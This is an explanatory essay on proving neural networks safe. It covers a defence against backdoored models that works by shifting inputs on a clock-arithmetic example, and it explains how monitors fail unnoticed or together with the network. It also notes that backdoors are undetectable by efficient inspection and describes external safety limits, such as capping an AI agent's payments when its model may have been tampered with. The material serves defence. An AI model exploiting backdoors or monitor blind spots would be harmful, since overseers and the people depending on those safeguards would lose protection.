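Suppose a model should multiply by 3 on a 12-hour clock, where 12 counts as 0. For the input 5, the right answer is 15 − 12 = 3, but a backdoor makes the model return 9. The customer picks a random number, say 4, and enters 4 and 5 + 4 = 9 instead of entering 5 directly. The model returns 0 and 3, and the difference, 3, is the right answer. Only two of the 12 possible random numbers would make the customer enter 5 by accident. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

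The defence doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require some knowledge of the function the model should have learned. The method that cleans a whole model assumes that the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few simple wave patterns largely describe. Another method takes less computation but protects only the inputs of interest. Nobody has shown that pedestrian recognition or language has the necessary structure, and adding two photographs doesn't produce a third whose label reveals anything about the first. For such tasks, customers have to rely on controlling who trains the network and how.

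### The monitor and the next update

Since engineers can't prove the network fault-free, they depend on monitors, which can also be faulty. Hodge and colleagues mention a temperature module that uses Celsius in a system that expects Fahrenheit. If a monitor that should reject freezing conditions reads 30 °F as 30 °C, it will accept an icy road.

A fault in a monitor can stay dormant for a long time because it has no effect until the network also fails. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful errors when it works, but is out of order, unnoticed, 1% of the time. Its real coverage is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so about twice as many errors get through. Regularly feeding the monitor an input that it should reject shortens the time a fault goes unnoticed. A second monitor that watches the first can have unnoticed faults too, unless it is simple enough to verify, such as one that only compares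 a distance with a limit.

It is also difficult to prove that a monitor and a network fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, they coincide in about one hour in 100 million. But engineers would need the same 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing as before to confirm that figure. Butler and Finelli made this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. Research on neural networks was slow to address it. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defence against common-cause failures.

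Updates weaken the evidence engineers have collected. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires reliability tests to use the same software version as the claim. If the million cars in the earlier example receive new software every 30 days, each version accumulates only 3 × 10⁷ hours. Even with no failures, those hours support a claimed failure rate of only 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target. A formal proof also applies only to one set of weights.

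*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes statistical methods for applying evidence from the old version to the new one. They can be used, for example, if the assessor can justify assuming that the update is an improvement. That assumption may be easy to defend for a small software correction, but retraining changes most of the weights, and a network that is better on average may be worse for people in winter coats. Engineers can check for this by running both versions on the same labelled images, but only for groups that appear in those images.

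### Impossible, too expensive or not yet done

These limits are of different kinds, and only some of them will yield to better tools:

| Goal | Obstacle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Show by sampling that a failure will never occur | An untested input may be the first to fail | Impossible in principle |
| Detect every possible backdoor by inspection | The theorems of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Impossible for any efficient test, if their assumptions hold |
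| Learn to detect all unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with no assumptions about either | Overlap, and too many possible divisions | Impossible in principle |
| Show a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by testing alone | 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for each version | Too expensive for most systems |
| Verify networks with billions of parameters | The number of cases | Too expensive today |
| Verify large networks exactly as a GPU runs them | Rounding and varying order of operations | Not yet done |
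| Have every verifier output a proof that others can check | Tools and formats | Not yet done |

Problems that fall under the last two kinds of limit can soon become ordinary engineering. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Comparable progress on the first three rows is impossible without changing the question, for instance by restricting the inputs or choosing a trusted supplier.

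### Safety without a fault-free network

Many safety engineers would say that a fault-free network is the wrong goal. Khlaaf stresses that safety means avoiding harm, which is different from meeting a specification. A self-driving car that always reaches the correct lane before a turn does what its designers specified, but may force other drivers to brake hard. So a network with no faults could still be part of an unsafe system.

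A faulty network can also be part of a safe system. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small network to move a simulated robot towards a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They counted a run as a *task failure* if the robot didn't reach the goal but did no harm, and as a *harmful failure* if it hit the obstacle. Of 100,000 runs, 90.35% succeeded, 4.18% were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures. All the harmful failures occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. The team used what they had learned from these failures to add a safety function outside the network. In one example, it reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700 while the robot still usually succeeded.

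This approach also makes the evidence easier to collect. If a network causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and a safety function fails in one of 100,000 such situations, harm occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 3,000 hours of tests to support the first figure and 300,000 simulated dangerous situations to support the second, both of which are feasible. However, the simulated situations must be ones in which the network really fails, because the safety function may also handle those situations poorly.

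The robot experiment was a favourable case because three known numbers described every situation and the harmful failures were all in one corner of that space. A camera image can't be described so simply. A safety function also needs a way to recognize danger without relying on the network. The factory robot's distance check and the limit on steering force described earlier both meet this condition. Similarly, if a separate program blocks every payment above $100, an AI agent can't lose more than that in a single payment, even if someone has tampered with its model.

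The approach is weakest where nothing outside the network can detect a problem. No simple limit separates good medical advice from bad, and a car can't brake for a pedestrian whom none of its sensors or programs has recognized. In these cases the safety argument still depends on how often the network is wrong.
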